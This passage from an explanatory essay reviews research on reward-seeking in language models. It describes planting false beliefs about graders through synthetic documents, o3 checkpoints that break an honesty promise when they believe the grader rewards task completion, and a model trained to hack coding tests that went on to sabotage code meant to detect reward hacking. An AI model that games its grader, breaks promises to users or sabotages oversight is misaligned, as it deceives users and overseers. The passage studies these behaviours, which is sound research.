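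In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's distinction. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, meaning a verifier or anything else that scores it, and lets beliefs about the grader guide what it does. They collect several signs that some models fit this description. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number but could see that a grader rewarded even ones, and in its reasoning it explicitly set the user's request aside. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easier-to-hack training tasks from harder ones. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had helped it earn reward.

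### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader usually do the same thing, because the grader usually rewards what users want. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what users want. Describing such a conflict in the prompt is an unreliable way to tell the two models apart, because a capable model may recognize the test and act accordingly.

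Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if an invented fact were true. One set might describe graders that favor double quotation marks in code and users who favor single ones. A second set reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

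gap = rate of double quotes when the grader favors them − rate when the users do.

A positive gap means the model chooses what the grader prefers. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy an example.

The method needs two authorities that disagree, because the result is ambiguous with only one. In early versions with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must favor it too, and adopted it. To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained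 to please.

They then applied it to early and late checkpoints (saved stages) of an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking its promise.

| Belief instilled by the documents | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
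| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The belief that graders reward completion hardly changed the late checkpoint's behavior, since it had broken the promise about as often before the extra training. The belief that graders reward honesty did change it. The model could keep the promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed graders reward.

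Across 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favor tended to grow during training, although the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps in conflicts that don't involve a grader, such as those between users and the leadership, stayed roughly flat. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too, so that explanation is unlikely.

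A developer who relied on the models' visible reasoning could have missed this large change in how they acted on their beliefs. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30% and 32% of their transcripts.

In effect, the documents announced a new bonus scheme. The late checkpoint's behavior changed at once, as a teacher's might on hearing about a bonus, although nobody rewarded it for honesty after the announcement. This weakens the contrast between paying a teacher and updating a model, at least for a model that has learned to act on beliefs about its grader. Some findings about how teachers respond to announced incentives could therefore apply to such models.

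We can't yet assume that all training with verifiable rewards has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Two Olmo models had also taken no shortcuts in the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues. o3 may not be typical, though one course project can't show whether the difference comes from the model, the training or the method of instilling beliefs.

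### What learning to hack does to other behavior

The o3 study found that a model trained to hack coding tests also changed in other ways, so developers may have more than a coding problem. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to hack tests, and its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. These preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style and had nothing to do with cheating.

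In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported more serious effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model ways to hack coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks where those hacks worked. As the model learned to hack, it also began to behave badly outside those tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect reward hacking. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its answers in conversation, but much of the misbehavior in agentic tasks remained.

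In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable on these tasks. The model in the experiment still learned to hack, but far less of the wider misbehavior followed. This is likely because a permitted hack is consistent with following instructions, whereas rewarding a hack without permission also strengthens the model's disregard for what the developer wants.

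Even with the remedy, the model still learns to cheat on the coding task. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as a partial mitigation that can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their model its knowledge of the hacks, so their results show what can follow once a model learns to hack, but not how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

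Biologists have an equation for the change in a population's average trait, and it covers both the teachers at the start of this section and a model in training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning:

change in average trait = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

For each member of the population, s is the amount of the trait, ω is the factor by which the member's share grows or shrinks, and Δs is the change in the member's trait. The covariance measures selection, and biologists call the other term transmission. In the opening example, the share of good teachers rose from 50% to 60% (ω = 1.2) and that of weak ones fell from 50% to 40% (ω = 0.8). Selection therefore contributed 0.02 SD (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.10), and harder work contributed the other 0.05 SD.

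For a language model, the members are its possible answers. An answer that flatters the user is just as flattering after an update as before, so Δs is zero and the whole change in flattery comes from changes in the answers' probabilities. If half of the answers flatter, and an update makes those 20% more likely and the rest 20% less likely, the share of flattering answers rises to 60%. A reward can cause this without measuring flattery, as long as it favors answers that happen to flatter.

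Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". In a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and action, they gave every run the same reward and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how it correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

They also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. This is a less pure case of hitchhiking, because copying a hint that is often right also earns reward, and may have been the easiest way to earn it for a model that was poor at arithmetic.

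The equation follows from the definitions and holds for any shift in probabilities, so its close match to the changes is not strong evidence for a theory of training. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so researchers can use the equation only to explain a change that has already happened. To predict which traits will spread, they need to know what kinds of training create the correlations.

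Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

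As a simplified example, suppose a trick gives an advantage of 1 on one kind of task and nothing elsewhere, while thinking about the grader gives an advantage of 0.2 on every task. With three equally common kinds of task, the trick's average advantage is 0.33, so training favors the trick more. With 100 equally common kinds, its average advantage is only 0.01, so training favors thinking about the grader much more.

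*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. It also finds that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the tasks must be for that reasoning to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor.

But a sincere effort to do what the user wants also works on every kind of task, so variety in training tasks favors both sincerity and reward-seeking over narrow tricks, without favoring either over the other. If a verifier is always right, the sincere model and the reward-seeking one get the same reward, but every mistake that a model can anticipate gives an advantage to the one that thinks about the verifier.

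### Selection among teachers and among behaviors

The comparison between a teaching workforce and a trained model holds for average rates of behavior. In both, the average can change because the mix changes, and a trait can become more common because it accompanies success, but only if it is already present. A bonus can't select good teachers who never apply, just as GRPO can't reinforce a solution the model never samples.

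The comparison between teacher sorting and model training fails because teachers choose for themselves. A teacher who expects to do well can seek out a bonus, and Brown and Andrabi's results suggest that this private knowledge is much of what makes sorting valuable. Training involves no such choice, because the procedure runs all of a model's attempts and uses only their results to determine which become more common.

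The members of a workforce are also separate people, so hiring one teacher who drills for exams doesn't make the others dishonest, though it may influence them. All of a model's behaviors come from the same parameters, so strengthening one can change another, even if the reward never applied to it. That is how a model trained to hack coding tests could come to sabotage other work, which counting the answers that passed would not have predicted. A teacher who leaves takes their habits with them, but a model can keep an ability it no longer uses, as the bluffing models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments did.

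A developer's choice between finished models is a closer counterpart to hiring. A developer who compared the early and late o3 checkpoints on coding scores alone would presumably have chosen the late one, which also had a stronger tendency to break a promise when the grader seemed to reward doing so.
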